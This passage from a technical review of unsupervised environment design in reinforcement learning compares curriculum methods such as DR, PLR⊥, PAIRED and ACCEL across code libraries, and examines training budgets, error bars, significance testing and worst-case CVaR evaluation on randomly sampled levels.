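| PLR | 1 | 30,000 | 245.76M |
| PLR⊥ | 2 | 15,000 | 491.52M |
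| PAIRED | 2, one for each student | 15,000 for each student | 491.52M |
| ACCEL | 2.25 | about 13,300 | 552.96M |

An equal-step budget is fairer when simulation takes a lot of compute, and an equal-update budget is fairer when learning does. In JaxUED, 245.76 million steps took 1.5 hours with DR and 1.0 hour with PLR⊥, because PLR⊥ skips half the updates. In an equal-time comparison, PLR⊥ would therefore have run for about 50% more steps than DR.

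When comparing libraries, Coward and colleagues gave PAIRED twice the usual number of steps, because the older libraries did not count the second student's steps. They also note that earlier ACCEL runs counted a replay round and the scoring of its edited levels as one round. Under that rule, 30,000 rounds contain about 442 million steps and 24,000 updates (own calculation).

They add no such note for PLR⊥, but its budget may have differed too. Jiang and colleagues report 30,000 updates for every method in the minimax library. If this means updates to the policy, PLR⊥ had 491.52 million steps there and half as many in JaxUED. The running times fit this reading. In the minimax library, PLR⊥ took 5 hours and DR took 3, while in JaxUED PLR⊥ took less time than DR. The longer time in the minimax library could also come from scoring and storing levels.

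A larger budget would probably have helped PLR⊥. In the 2021 experiments, going from 250 to 500 million steps raised its average from 0.6 to 0.7. A similar gain would account for more than half of the difference between 0.66 in JaxUED and 0.82 in the minimax library's later results. Budget cannot explain why DR scored 0.14 higher in JaxUED, because DR had the same budget in both.

### What happens to unfinished episodes

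DR's higher score may be due to what the program does at the end of a round. Replay methods begin each round with a new batch of levels. If the agent finishes a level early, it restarts that level, which provides more attempts for estimating regret. When the round ends, the program abandons any unfinished episode.

In JaxUED's version of DR, the agent moves to a new random maze after every episode, and an unfinished episode continues in the next round. Coward and colleagues consider this standard and describe the replay-style alternative as "potentially flawed" for DR. They therefore separated the DR and PLR code, which they contrast with the minimax library.

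Repeating each maze until the end of the round would reduce the variety of mazes a DR agent sees. An agent that needs 40 steps per maze sees about 205 different mazes in a round if it gets a new one after each attempt, but only 32 if it repeats them (own calculation). Over 30,000 rounds, that is about 6 million mazes compared with fewer than 1 million.

Moving on to new mazes and abandoning unfinished episodes would cause a different problem. An episode that starts at step 200 has only 56 steps left, which is enough for a short route but not for a long, winding one. The agent would then get less practice at the ends of long routes, which many of the test mazes have.

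Both effects would lower DR's score, so they are consistent with the difference between the minimax library and JaxUED. But Coward and colleagues did not test their version of DR with the old resets, so nobody knows how much the resets matter. Another of their results suggests the effect may be small. Plain PLR repeats each level until the end of the round, and half its rounds use random mazes, yet it solved 72% of attempts in JaxUED, slightly more than DR.

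### Whose settings?

The two rewrites also chose their settings differently. Jiang and colleagues tuned each method separately, running each combination of settings they tried five times. For DR, the values they list for the learning rate, the discount factor and two other settings allow 144 combinations. For PLR⊥, they list values for five more settings, which brings the total to 10,368 (own calculation). They tried only some of these, but replay methods had more chances to find a good combination. As in 2021, they chose the best combinations using three of the test mazes.

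Coward and colleagues instead gave all methods the same values for the settings they share. The main values match those that the minimax library's search had chosen for DR and PAIRED. For PLR⊥, that search had halved the learning rate and dropped the bonus for varied actions, which it kept for DR. PLR⊥ therefore ran in JaxUED with settings that had suited DR in minimax, which may have held it back.

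JaxUED also lowers the learning rate gradually during training, which is not among the minimax library's listed settings. Any of these choices could affect the scores, and neither team tested them one at a time.

The S5 experiment suggests how much such details can matter. Within the minimax library, replacing the LSTM with S5 reduced PLR⊥'s lead over DR from 0.27 to 0.10. DR's score hardly changed, so almost all of the reduction came from a drop in PLR⊥'s score. Jiang and colleagues re-tuned the settings for S5 and describe S5 agents as more sensitive to settings and more variable between runs. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the network, but it shows that the gap can shrink by more than half with the same library and curriculum.

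Increasing the number of parallel mazes from 32 to 2,048 also significantly improved solve rates for versions of PLR⊥ and ACCEL that search and train in parallel. Comparisons between libraries therefore need to use the same number of mazes in each round, as in the three-library table.

The main explanations for the disagreement between the rewrites are the reset rule, the budget for PLR⊥ and the shared settings, but all three remain conjecture. The 2021 experiments isolated the effect of a longer budget on PLR⊥, but only in dcd and with 25 walls. Testing two of these explanations in JaxUED would now take little computing. Ten DR runs with the old resets would take about 15 hours, and ten PLR⊥ runs with 30,000 updates would take about 20 (own calculation).

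### The 25-wall mazes again

JaxUED's main results come from training mazes with at most 60 walls. Coward and colleagues also trained agents with a limit of 25 walls, the setting where the methods' results had differed most clearly in 2021. They did not report results for ACCEL at this limit.

| Experiments | DR | PLR | PLR⊥ | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcd, 2021, 25 walls | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
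| JaxUED, 25 walls | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| JaxUED, 60 walls | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

In JaxUED, DR performed best, the two replay methods were almost equal, and PAIRED came last. Only PAIRED had the same rank as in 2021. Coward and colleagues describe DR's advantage at 25 walls as significant.

The test sets differed: the 2021 averages cover eight mazes, while JaxUED used the larger suite from the minimax library. This could change the averages, but it is unlikely to explain the reversal on its own, because PLR⊥ also did well on a larger suite in dcd. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, PLR⊥ with a 25-wall limit solved 64% of attempts at twelve mazes.

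PLR⊥ had fewer updates, but that doesn't fully explain the reversal either. Plain PLR learns from every round, so it had as many updates as DR, yet it scored 0.07 lower than DR. DR's resets could have helped it at 25 walls, as they could at 60.

These results also complicate the debate over the wall limit. In JaxUED, PLR scored 0.03 above DR at 60 walls but 0.07 below it at 25. If a teacher mainly makes up for poor random mazes, replay should have helped more at 25 walls. The results also don't support the ceiling explanation, in which easy tests hide the benefits of UED, because PLR did not pull ahead when scores fell. Very sparse random mazes may give replay methods little worth storing, but that would not explain why PLR⊥ did so well with the 25-wall limit in dcd.

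PAIRED lost the most from the lower limit, falling from 0.61 to 0.17. Its generator can place 25 walls anywhere, so in principle it could build more useful mazes than DR produces by chance, but it evidently did not learn to do so reliably. The standard deviation across runs was 0.16, almost as large as the mean.

### The first rewrite, from PAIRED's code to dcd

dcd was itself a rewrite. When Jiang and colleagues added PAIRED to it in 2021, they changed much of the original set-up.

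| Part of the set-up | PAIRED in 2020 | PAIRED in dcd, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's view | 5×5 tiles | 7×7 tiles |
| Training passes over each batch of data | 20 | 5 |
| Order of building | Agent, goal, walls | Walls first, then agent and goal |
| Main wall limit | 50 | 25 |
| Length of training | 3 billion steps | 250 million steps |

A 7×7 view covers almost twice as many tiles as a 5×5 view, so the agent can see further down a corridor, which should make the test mazes easier. With fewer passes over each batch, the agent learns less from it but is less likely to overfit.

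The order of building affects how much control the generator has. In dcd, if the generator places the agent or goal on a wall, the program moves it to a random empty tile. The generator can still produce an exact layout by placing both on empty tiles.

Jiang and colleagues compared 5 passes with 20 in a small search over settings. They used three runs per setting and reported only the best setting, so the size of the effect is unknown. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 paper compares the two versions of PAIRED with matching settings, so nobody can trace PAIRED's lower scores in dcd to any one change.

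The same problem affects another claim from 2021. Jiang and colleagues report that PLR and PLR⊥ significantly outperformed the published PAIRED results well before 250 million steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. The replay agents had the wider view and the PAIRED agents did not, so this comparison can't show how much of the reduction in training steps came from replay. Their comparison within dcd is better evidence because all the agents had the same view.

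### Re-tuning PAIRED in 2023

PAIRED's poor results in dcd were partly due to tuning. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* traces them to two problems. In the mazes, the generator settled too early on a narrow range of designs and built increasingly sparse mazes. In the racing game, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never caught up.

The remedy for the first problem is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

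H = −Σ p(a) · log p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of action a. A generator that chooses evenly among 169 tiles has an entropy of about 5.1, and one that always picks the same tile has an entropy of zero (own calculation, with natural logarithms). Adding a small multiple of H to the reward encourages the generator to keep trying different designs. The team also gave both students a bonus of this kind.

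For the second problem, the team used behaviour cloning. At regular intervals, the protagonist's training loss gains an extra term,

c · D(antagonist ‖ protagonist),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the protagonist's action probabilities are from the antagonist's, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-way version, the antagonist copies the protagonist as well.

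The table shows mean solve rates on twelve test mazes over five runs, and mean returns on the Formula One circuits over ten runs.

| Version of PAIRED | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0 to 60 walls | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonuses | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| One-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| Bonuses and one-way cloning | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
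| Bonuses and two-way cloning | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Replay method, for comparison | 0.64 (PLR⊥) | 0.61 (ACCEL) | 531 (PLR⊥) |

Entropy bonuses improved PAIRED in all three settings. In the racing game they raised its return from 26 to 498, which closed most of the gap to PLR⊥. Everything ran in dcd, so these results isolate the effect of the bonuses better than any comparison between libraries can. They also show that learning to build levels does not inevitably lead to the low scores from 2021.

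Cloning was less dependable. The two-way version, combined with entropy bonuses, gave the best result in the racing game, but in the mazes with 0 to 60 walls, adding either kind of cloning to the bonuses lowered the average. The team suggests that cloning helps when one student has fallen behind, and that in the 25-wall mazes the two students were already about equally good.

The paper concludes that PAIRED can match or exceed the best existing methods. This is true of the best version in the racing game and roughly true of the best version in the 25-wall mazes. But a different version did best in each setting, and no version matched the replay method in all three. Someone with a new environment would have to find out which version works there.

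PAIRED also received more tuning than its rivals. For the bonuses alone, the team lists up to 20 combinations in the racing game and 16 in the mazes (own calculation). They tested each setting on three mazes or circuits that also count towards the final score. The racing results for PLR⊥ match those from 2021 on every circuit, so PLR⊥ got no new search. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues had already tried 0.01, one of the generator bonuses that worked in the 25-wall mazes, but they settled on zero. The best settings in 2023 used 0.01 with a smaller bonus for the students, a combination the earlier search had not included.

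PAIRED's two students together trained for about 492 million steps in the mazes with 0 to 60 walls (own calculation), more than ACCEL's 400 million. The 2023 paper points out that PAIRED trained for fewer steps than ACCEL, which makes PAIRED's result look more impressive, but its figure of 250 million steps for PAIRED counts only one student.

In a final experiment, the team replaced PAIRED's learned generator with ACCEL's random edits and used the gap between the two students to choose levels. With one-way cloning, this combination solved 79% of attempts over ten runs, compared with 75% for ACCEL. This result is some evidence that a second student can be useful, but it does not support learned generators, because this version has none.

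## How many training runs a claim needs

The JAX rewrites give conflicting results on whether PLR⊥ beats DR, and many of the gaps between methods are smaller than 0.1. Retraining the same method with a different seed can change its score by that much. The seed fixes a run's random choices, including the network's starting weights and the levels it draws. Whether a gap of 0.1 is meaningful therefore depends on how much scores usually vary between runs of the same method.

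### Runs and episodes

A typical maze experiment trains ten agents per method and lets each agent attempt every test maze 100 times. That makes 1,000 attempts per maze but only ten independent results, because all of one agent's attempts share the same training. With n runs and m attempts per run, the standard error of the mean solve rate is

SE = √(σ²_run / n + σ²_attempt / (n·m)),

where σ_run is the standard deviation between agents' true solve rates and σ_attempt is the standard deviation of a single attempt. Extra attempts shrink only the second term, which is usually tiny already.

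*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread between runs for each of twelve hand-designed mazes. PACE is a replay method that scores a level by how much training on it changes the weights of the agent's network. On Maze 2, the paper's ten DR agents solved 40% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If all ten had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only 0.05. The scores must have been close to all or nothing, as on Labyrinth in 2022, with roughly four agents that nearly always solved the maze and six that nearly always failed. The standard error of the mean is 0.15, and it would still be 0.15 with 1,000 attempts per agent (own calculation).

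Testing one agent 1,000 times gives its solve rate a 95% margin of at most about 3 percentage points, but it doesn't measure how much solve rates vary between training runs. On Maze 2, one agent could have a solve rate of 0% and an agent trained with the next seed 100%, and a single run gives no way to estimate how likely that is. Testing two agents ten times each would at least have a chance of revealing such a difference.

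Averaging over many mazes reduces the variation between runs, since an agent that fails one maze may solve another. In JaxUED with up to 60 walls, the average over the whole suite had a standard deviation between runs of 0.05 to 0.09 for DR and the replay methods.

### Five kinds of error bar

In UED papers, "±" or a thin line on a chart can represent at least five different quantities. Dennis and colleagues used 95% confidence intervals in 2020, and Jiang and colleagues used standard errors and interquartile ranges in 2021. Both JAX libraries report standard deviations in their tables, and the main chart by Coward and colleagues shows the lowest and highest of ten runs.

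The next table converts one type of error bar into another for a method whose runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. It gives the full length of each bar and assumes scores follow a normal distribution (own calculation).

| Error bar | What it describes | Length with 5 runs | Length with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± standard deviation | Spread of the runs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ± standard error | Uncertainty of the mean | 0.04 | 0.03 |
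| 95% confidence interval | Uncertainty of the mean | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Interquartile range | Middle half of the runs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Minimum to maximum | All the runs | 0.12 on average | 0.15 on average |

For the same ten runs, the longest of these error bars is about five times as long as the shortest. Adding runs shrinks standard errors and confidence intervals but widens the range from minimum to maximum.

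Sometimes an error bar measures variation between mazes rather than between training runs. Yuan and colleagues report an average solve rate of 0.828 ± 0.198 for PACE over the twelve mazes, and they describe the margin on every entry in the table as a deviation over ten seeds. But 0.198 is the standard deviation of PACE's twelve maze averages, and the 0.230 reported for DR is likewise the standard deviation of its twelve maze averages (own calculation). These margins reflect differences in difficulty between mazes, so they can't show whether another ten runs would give a similar average.

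That leaves PACE's lead over PLR, 0.828 to 0.701, hard to assess. Estimating the lead's standard error from the published deviations for single mazes requires an assumption about how an agent's scores on different mazes are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the lead is 3.8 times its standard error, which would be convincing. If they are perfectly correlated, it is only 1.3 times, which would not be (own calculation).

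### Testing the library results

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both methods vary equally:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s is the standard deviation between runs. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the two methods had the same true mean. With ten runs each, t has to exceed about 2.1 to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

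The table applies the test to the published means and standard deviations from the three code libraries, assuming each comes from ten runs (own calculation).

| Comparison | Difference | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| dcd: PLR⊥ minus DR | +0.09 | 4.4 | below 0.001 |
| minimax library, later version: PLR⊥ minus DR | +0.27 | 15.9 | below 0.001 |
| JaxUED, 60 walls: PLR minus DR | +0.03 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| JaxUED, 60 walls: ACCEL minus DR | +0.03 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
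| JaxUED, 60 walls: PLR⊥ minus DR | −0.03 | −0.9 | 0.37 |
| JaxUED, 60 walls: PAIRED minus DR | −0.08 | −1.5 | 0.16 |
| JaxUED, 25 walls: PLR minus DR | −0.07 | −1.4 | 0.19 |
| JaxUED, 25 walls: PLR⊥ minus DR | −0.08 | −1.7 | 0.11 |
| JaxUED, 25 walls: PAIRED minus DR | −0.37 | −5.9 | below 0.001 |

In JaxUED with 60 walls, no method differs significantly from DR. The methods may still differ, but the results limit by how much. The 95% confidence interval for PLR⊥'s lead over DR runs from −0.10 to +0.04, so a lead of 0.09, as in dcd, would be surprising in JaxUED.

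Random variation between seeds cannot explain why the two rewrites disagree. PLR⊥'s lead differs between them by 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.04. The leads still differ by almost five standard errors with the lower PLR⊥ score that Coward and colleagues quoted for the minimax library. The cause must be a difference in the code, the settings or the training budget.

The dcd result is less secure than its t of 4.4 suggests. The margins that Jiang and colleagues label as standard deviations over ten runs probably come from the five-run experiments of 2022, which gave standard errors for individual mazes. If 0.05 and 0.04 are also standard errors, t falls to 1.4 and p rises to 0.20, which would make the lead inconclusive.

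Coward and colleagues also state that DR "significantly" outperforms every other method when training mazes have at most 25 walls. By Welch's test, the difference is significant only against PAIRED. The difference from PLR⊥ would not be significant even with the most favourable values before rounding, which give a t of about 2.0. Coward and colleagues name no test, and they make the claim next to a chart of interquartile means, which could separate the methods more clearly than ordinary means do. The published means for 25 walls are only weak evidence that DR beats replay in this code.

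### What five runs can detect

Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, which is typical of the replay methods in JaxUED. The middle column below gives the smallest observed difference that reaches p = 0.05. The last column gives the true difference that an experiment of that size would detect 80% of the time (own calculation).

| Runs per method | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
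|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With five runs, an observed difference below about 0.12 is not significant. Most of the gaps between replay methods and DR in the library results are smaller than that. Detecting a true difference of 0.03 four times out of five would require about 113 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 0.09 would require 14.

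Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. If one method is really better by 0.06, five runs can show a significant difference only when chance makes the measured gap at least twice as large. If researchers mostly report significant gains from five runs, the reported gains will therefore be too large, even if every calculation is correct.

### When noise helps a method

A method can count as "not significantly worse than the best" because its results are erratic. Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen curricula on four-legged robots and report a top group for each robot and set of terrain. The group contains the method with the highest mean and every method that is not significantly worse in a Welch test over five runs. The table shows part of their result for the W01-TEK robot on random terrain of low difficulty. The t values are calculated from the published figures.

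| Curriculum | Terrains solved | t against the best | In the top group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, with edits that also enlarge obstacles | 91.2 ± 0.4% | – | Yes |
| DR on easy terrain | 90.2 ± 0.7% | 2.8 | No |
| DR on terrain of mixed difficulty | 89.9 ± 1.1% | 2.5 | Yes |
| ACCEL, scored by learning progress | 89.9 ± 0.6% | 4.0 | No |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 70.3 ± 26.4% | 1.8 | Yes |

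The test puts PAIRED with two-way cloning in the top group, 21 points behind the best method, but excludes DR on easy terrain, which is only one point behind. PAIRED's scores vary so much between runs that the test can't rule out a tie with the best method. Its mean and standard deviation could come from four runs at 82% and one at 23%, for example, and all five would then be worse than a typical run of DR on easy terrain.

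Gilewicz and colleagues point out this case and warn that membership in a top group does not show that a method is equal to the best. Another robot never learned to walk in some runs, and the extra variance widened one top group to eight methods. Counting how often each curriculum appears in a top group has the same flaw.

The confidence interval for PAIRED with two-way cloning runs from about 37% to past 100%, while the interval for DR on easy terrain runs from 89% to 91% (own calculation). Anyone who needs one working robot would therefore choose DR on easy terrain.

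### Interquartile means, bootstraps and probabilities of improvement

Many newer papers use the aggregate statistics that Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended in 2021 for reinforcement-learning experiments with few runs. The best known is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. With ten training runs, each tested on twelve mazes, it averages the middle 60 of the 120 scores.

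On mazes that agents solve always or never, this average behaves oddly. If a method's scores are 1 in a share p of cases and 0 in the rest, its interquartile mean is

(p − 0.25) / 0.5, for p between 0.25 and 0.75.

Solve rates of 60% and 70% become interquartile means of 70% and 90%, which doubles the gap (own calculation). The uncertainty also doubles, so the difference is no more significant, although it looks larger on a chart. At a solve rate of 75%, the interquartile mean is already 100%, even though a quarter of all cases failed. PACE's scores are less extreme, but its interquartile mean is 96.4%, compared with a plain average of 82.8%.

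Yuan et al. and Teoh et al. also report the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, counting scores above the target as zero shortfall. Teoh et al. give a 95% solve rate as an example target. In the PACE results, every gap equals one minus the average solve rate (own calculation), so the target must have been 100% and the gap adds no information beyond the mean.

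For uncertainty, the usual companion is the stratified bootstrap. Gilewicz and colleagues use it to combine five robots with five runs each.

1. For each robot, rescale the scores so that the worst method's mean is 0 and the best method's is 1.
2. For each robot, draw five runs at random from a method's five, allowing repeats.
3. Compute the interquartile mean of the 25 scores drawn.
4. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

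Resampling runs separately for each robot (the "stratified" part) keeps every robot equally represented. The bootstrap doesn't assume normally distributed results, but it can only resample the runs already collected. For the mean of five runs on a single test, a simple bootstrap interval is typically about 37% shorter than a t-test interval (own calculation), so it understates the uncertainty. Pooling several robots reduces this problem.

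In the maze experiments, one agent supplies the scores on all twelve mazes, whereas each robot has its own separately trained agents. If agents tend to do well or badly across mazes, a bootstrap that redraws runs independently for each maze would understate the uncertainty, because it treats an agent's twelve scores as unrelated. Redrawing whole agents, with all twelve scores attached, avoids this.

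The probability of improvement answers a different question, namely how often a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y:

P(X > Y) = share of pairs in which X scores higher + half the share of ties.

When there are several tests or robots, researchers average the result over them. If scores are normally distributed, PLR has a 62% chance of beating DR based on the JaxUED figures, and PLR⊥ has a 92% chance based on the dcd figures, again read as standard deviations (own calculation). The statistic ignores the size of a win, so a method that was always better by a tenth of a point would score 100%. It also needs its own confidence interval, since ten runs can put it well above 50% by luck.

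### Many comparisons at once

When two methods are equally good, a test with a threshold of p = 0.05 still finds a significant difference one time in twenty. The five methods in JaxUED form ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one pair would look significantly different 40% of the time (own calculation). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. PLR⊥'s lead in the minimax library is easily significant at that threshold.

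The robot benchmark involves far more tests. Determining each top group takes 13 comparisons with the best method, and there are 20 groups, so the published results rest on 260 tests. Gilewicz and colleagues state that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The method with the highest mean was probably also lucky, which makes the others look worse than they are. Among fourteen equally good methods with five runs each, the best and the worst would differ at p < 0.05 in about half of all experiments (own calculation).

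Correcting for this would make the top groups larger. On W01-TEK, DR on easy terrain has a p-value of about 0.03 and would rejoin the top group under a threshold of 0.05/13. With five runs, a strict threshold often fails to separate the methods, and a loose one separates methods that don't actually differ. Only more runs solve both problems.

Tuning adds comparisons that never appear in a results table. Yuan and colleagues list search settings that allow 210 combinations, and they chose among these using the same twelve mazes they used for the final scores. No correction to the final p-value accounts for that choice.

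### What the papers report

| Work | Runs per method | Error bars | Test levels | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, 2020 | 5 | 95% confidence interval | Designed and scattered mazes | PAIRED, DR, return-minimising teacher |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2021 | 10 | Standard error, interquartile range | 8 mazes, 20 racing circuits | DR, PAIRED, REPAIRED, PLR, PLR⊥ |
| Coward and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | Standard deviation, minimum to maximum | Maze suite | DR, PAIRED, PLR, PLR⊥, ACCEL |
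| Teoh and colleagues, 2025 | 5 | Interquartile range for mazes, standard error for walking | 9 mazes, 6 terrains, 20 circuits | CENIE, DR, PAIRED, PLR⊥, ACCEL and two others |
| Monette and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | Standard error | Mazes and two harder games | Their own method, DR, PLR, SFL |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | Standard error | Fixed random levels in three games | Their own method, DR, PAIRED, ACCEL |
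| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | Standard deviation, 95% interval | 13 mazes, 20 levels of a survival game | PACE, DR, PLR, PLR⊥, ACCEL |
| Gilewicz and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | Standard deviation | Random and structured terrain | 14 curricula |

The number of runs has not grown in six years, although maze runs have become far faster. Using only five runs was understandable when each took days. Running time no longer justifies so few runs for mazes, though it may still do so for heavier simulations.

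Publishing every run's score on every test level would help more than any particular choice of error bar. Readers could then compute any statistic they wanted, so mislabelled error margins would do little harm.

### When to stop training

Adding seeds does not help if every run stops at a misleading point in training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, from November 2026, tracked agents over billions of steps in Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles built from shapes, joints and thrusters. It used five seeds and reported interquartile means with 95% bootstrap intervals.

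After two billion steps, agents trained with PLR earned more reward on random levels than those trained with DR, but their networks showed signs of deterioration. The networks' internal responses to different situations had become more alike, and their predictions of future reward were worse at ranking situations from good to bad. The weights grew most and the ranking worsened most in the most complex puzzles. PLR also kept giving high priority to levels that the agents rarely solved. Replay scores depend on the network's predictions, so a deteriorating network can also distort the choice of levels.

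The researchers then changed how the agent learns, but not the curriculum rule. They capped the size of the weights in the network that predicts reward, and had the network predict probabilities over ranges of reward instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved PLR, ACCEL, SFL and DR with the same number of steps. Some apparent weaknesses in a curriculum may therefore come from the learner, so a new method tested with a more stable learner needs to be compared with baselines that use the same learner.

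On the simplest puzzles, the researchers extended PLR training from two to five billion steps. The ordinary agent's return declined while the stabilised agent kept improving, so the gap widened. An experiment that stopped at two billion steps would have underestimated the benefit of stabilising, however many seeds it used.

These experiments do not show which of the symptoms causes the decline. The researchers chose the two changes after trying several on the simplest puzzles, and they tested only one learning algorithm. They extended only PLR to five billion steps, so it is unknown whether DR would have caught up with it.

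## Worst-case scores on randomly sampled levels

The theory behind UED concerns worst-case performance. An average over a dozen hand-drawn mazes is weak evidence about that, even when more seeds and longer training make the average more precise. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that comes closer to measuring the worst case by drawing thousands of levels at random and scoring each agent on the ones it handles worst. The paper used this test to argue that the usual estimates of regret are poor, and to introduce SFL, which chooses levels by learnability instead.

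### The protocol

1. Draw 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones, where the goal can be reached.
2. Let a trained agent play each level for 10 episodes and record its solve rate.
3. Pick out the α% of levels with the lowest solve rates.
4. Let the agent play those levels again, and average the new solve rates.
5. Do this for every training run, and report the mean and standard error over runs.

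The result is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, where it is the average loss in the worst α% of cases. Written out,

CVaR_α = (1/k) · Σ over θ in W of p₂(θ), with k = αN/100,

where N is the number of levels, W is the set of k levels with the lowest solve rates in the first round of play, and p₂(θ) is the solve rate on level θ in the second. At α = 1% the average covers 100 levels, and at α = 100% it is the ordinary mean solve rate.

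Each agent has its own set W, so two agents with the same CVaR may fail on entirely different levels. If reaching the goal earns a flat reward of 1, regret on a solvable level is one minus the solve rate, and 1 − CVaR is the agent's average regret on the levels in W. The test is therefore closer to the minimax regret guarantee than a holdout suite is, although the guarantee concerns the single worst level in Θ.

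### Why the agent plays the worst levels twice

Selecting the levels with the lowest scores also selects for bad luck. If an agent has a true solve rate of 0.5 on every level and tries each one four times, its number of successes on each level follows a binomial distribution.

| Successes in 4 attempts | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

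The worst quarter of the levels consists of the 6.25% with no successes and another 18.75% with one success, which is a solve rate of 0.25. Their average is

(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25) / 25 = 0.1875,

or about 0.19, although no level is harder than any other. Gilewicz and colleagues found the same figure in a simulation with 2,000 levels. Ten attempts per level don't remove the problem if α is small. The worst 1% would then appear to score 0.09 (own calculation). Playing the chosen levels again gives about 0.5, the right answer, because the new episodes had no part in the choice.

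The second round tends to give a worst-case score that is too high. It scores the selected levels fairly, but some of them are ordinary levels on which the agent was unlucky in the first round. Suppose 100 of 10,000 levels have a true solve rate of 0.5 and the rest 0.9, so the true CVaR at 1% is 0.50. After ten attempts at each level, only about 66 of the 100 lowest-scoring levels would be truly hard, and the second-round score would be 0.64. The first-round score would be 0.46, which is closer in this case (own calculation). Published worst-case scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, and more episodes in the first round would reduce this error.

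Gilewicz and colleagues use a two-way version called cross-fitting. Their robots play every level in two separate passes of four episodes. The researchers rank the levels on the first pass and score the worst quarter on the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. This gives 0.49 in the simulation with equal levels. The estimate is less noisy than with one direction alone because every episode counts for both ranking and scoring.

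However, four episodes give little evidence of whether a terrain is hard or the robot was unlucky. On moderately difficult terrain (difficulty d = 0.25), the W01-TEK robot trained with DR succeeded in 84.5% of all episodes and 84.6% of those on its "worst" quarter, so the worst-case score added nothing. The robot also failed 13% of the time on flat ground, so most of its failures probably had little to do with the terrain. The score was more informative for the Barkour robot, where DR on easy terrain scored 59.5% overall and 48.4% on the worst quarter.

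### Comparing two methods level by level

Rutherford and colleagues compare methods level by level, because CVaR doesn't show whether one method is better on nearly every level or whether two methods fail on different levels. They average each method's solve rate on a level over all its training runs, then sort the 10,000 levels into a 10×10 grid with one method's solve rate along each side. For levels on the diagonal, the two solve rates are within about ten percentage points of each other. For levels off the diagonal, one method does better.

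Chance also moves levels off the diagonal. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore calculate how much the scores of two identical policies would differ because of episode sampling alone. With 40 episodes per method on each level, two policies that both solve a level half the time would differ by 9 percentage points on average (own calculation). A larger gap shows that the trained agents differ, but not that the methods do, because the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

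### Testing the regret estimates

The two common estimates of regret, positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), both use V(o), the network's prediction of future reward when the agent's observation is o. PVL is

PVL = (1/T) · Σ over t of max(Aₜ, 0),

Aₜ = Σ over k ≥ t of (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ, with δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ).

Here T is the length of the episode, rₜ is the reward at step t, and δₜ is the surprise in one step: how much better things turned out than the network had predicted. Aₜ adds up the surprises from step t onwards and gives later ones less weight, because γ and λ are slightly below 1. The maximum discards every Aₜ below zero. MaxMC is

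MaxMC = (1/T) · Σ over t of (R_max − V(oₜ)),

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on that level.

MaxMC and PVL can both rank levels in the wrong order. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, and the agent sees so little of its surroundings that the network predicts a return of about 0.6 throughout two different levels. The agent always solves the first level, so its true regret there is 0. It has never solved the second, which is solvable, so its true regret there is 1. MaxMC gives the first level a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. PVL is positive for the first level, where the return is higher than predicted, and close to zero for the second.

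Mead and colleagues point out that this bias keeps a replay method from filling its store with impossible levels, because those levels also get low scores.

To test the estimates in practice, Rutherford and colleagues used one agent trained in JaxNav, their simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates an 11×11-metre map using a laser range-finder and the direction of its goal. They collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of solve rate from 0 to 1, had the agent replay them, and compared the scores with the solve rates.

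The correlation with solve rate was 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL. On solvable levels a good estimate of regret should fall as the solve rate rises, so these correlations have the wrong sign. An older score, which averages the absolute size of the prediction errors, had a correlation of 0.07. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, the score that SFL uses, and PVL correlated with it only weakly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is inaccurate predictions by the network, since an agent that sees so little cannot predict well how it will do.

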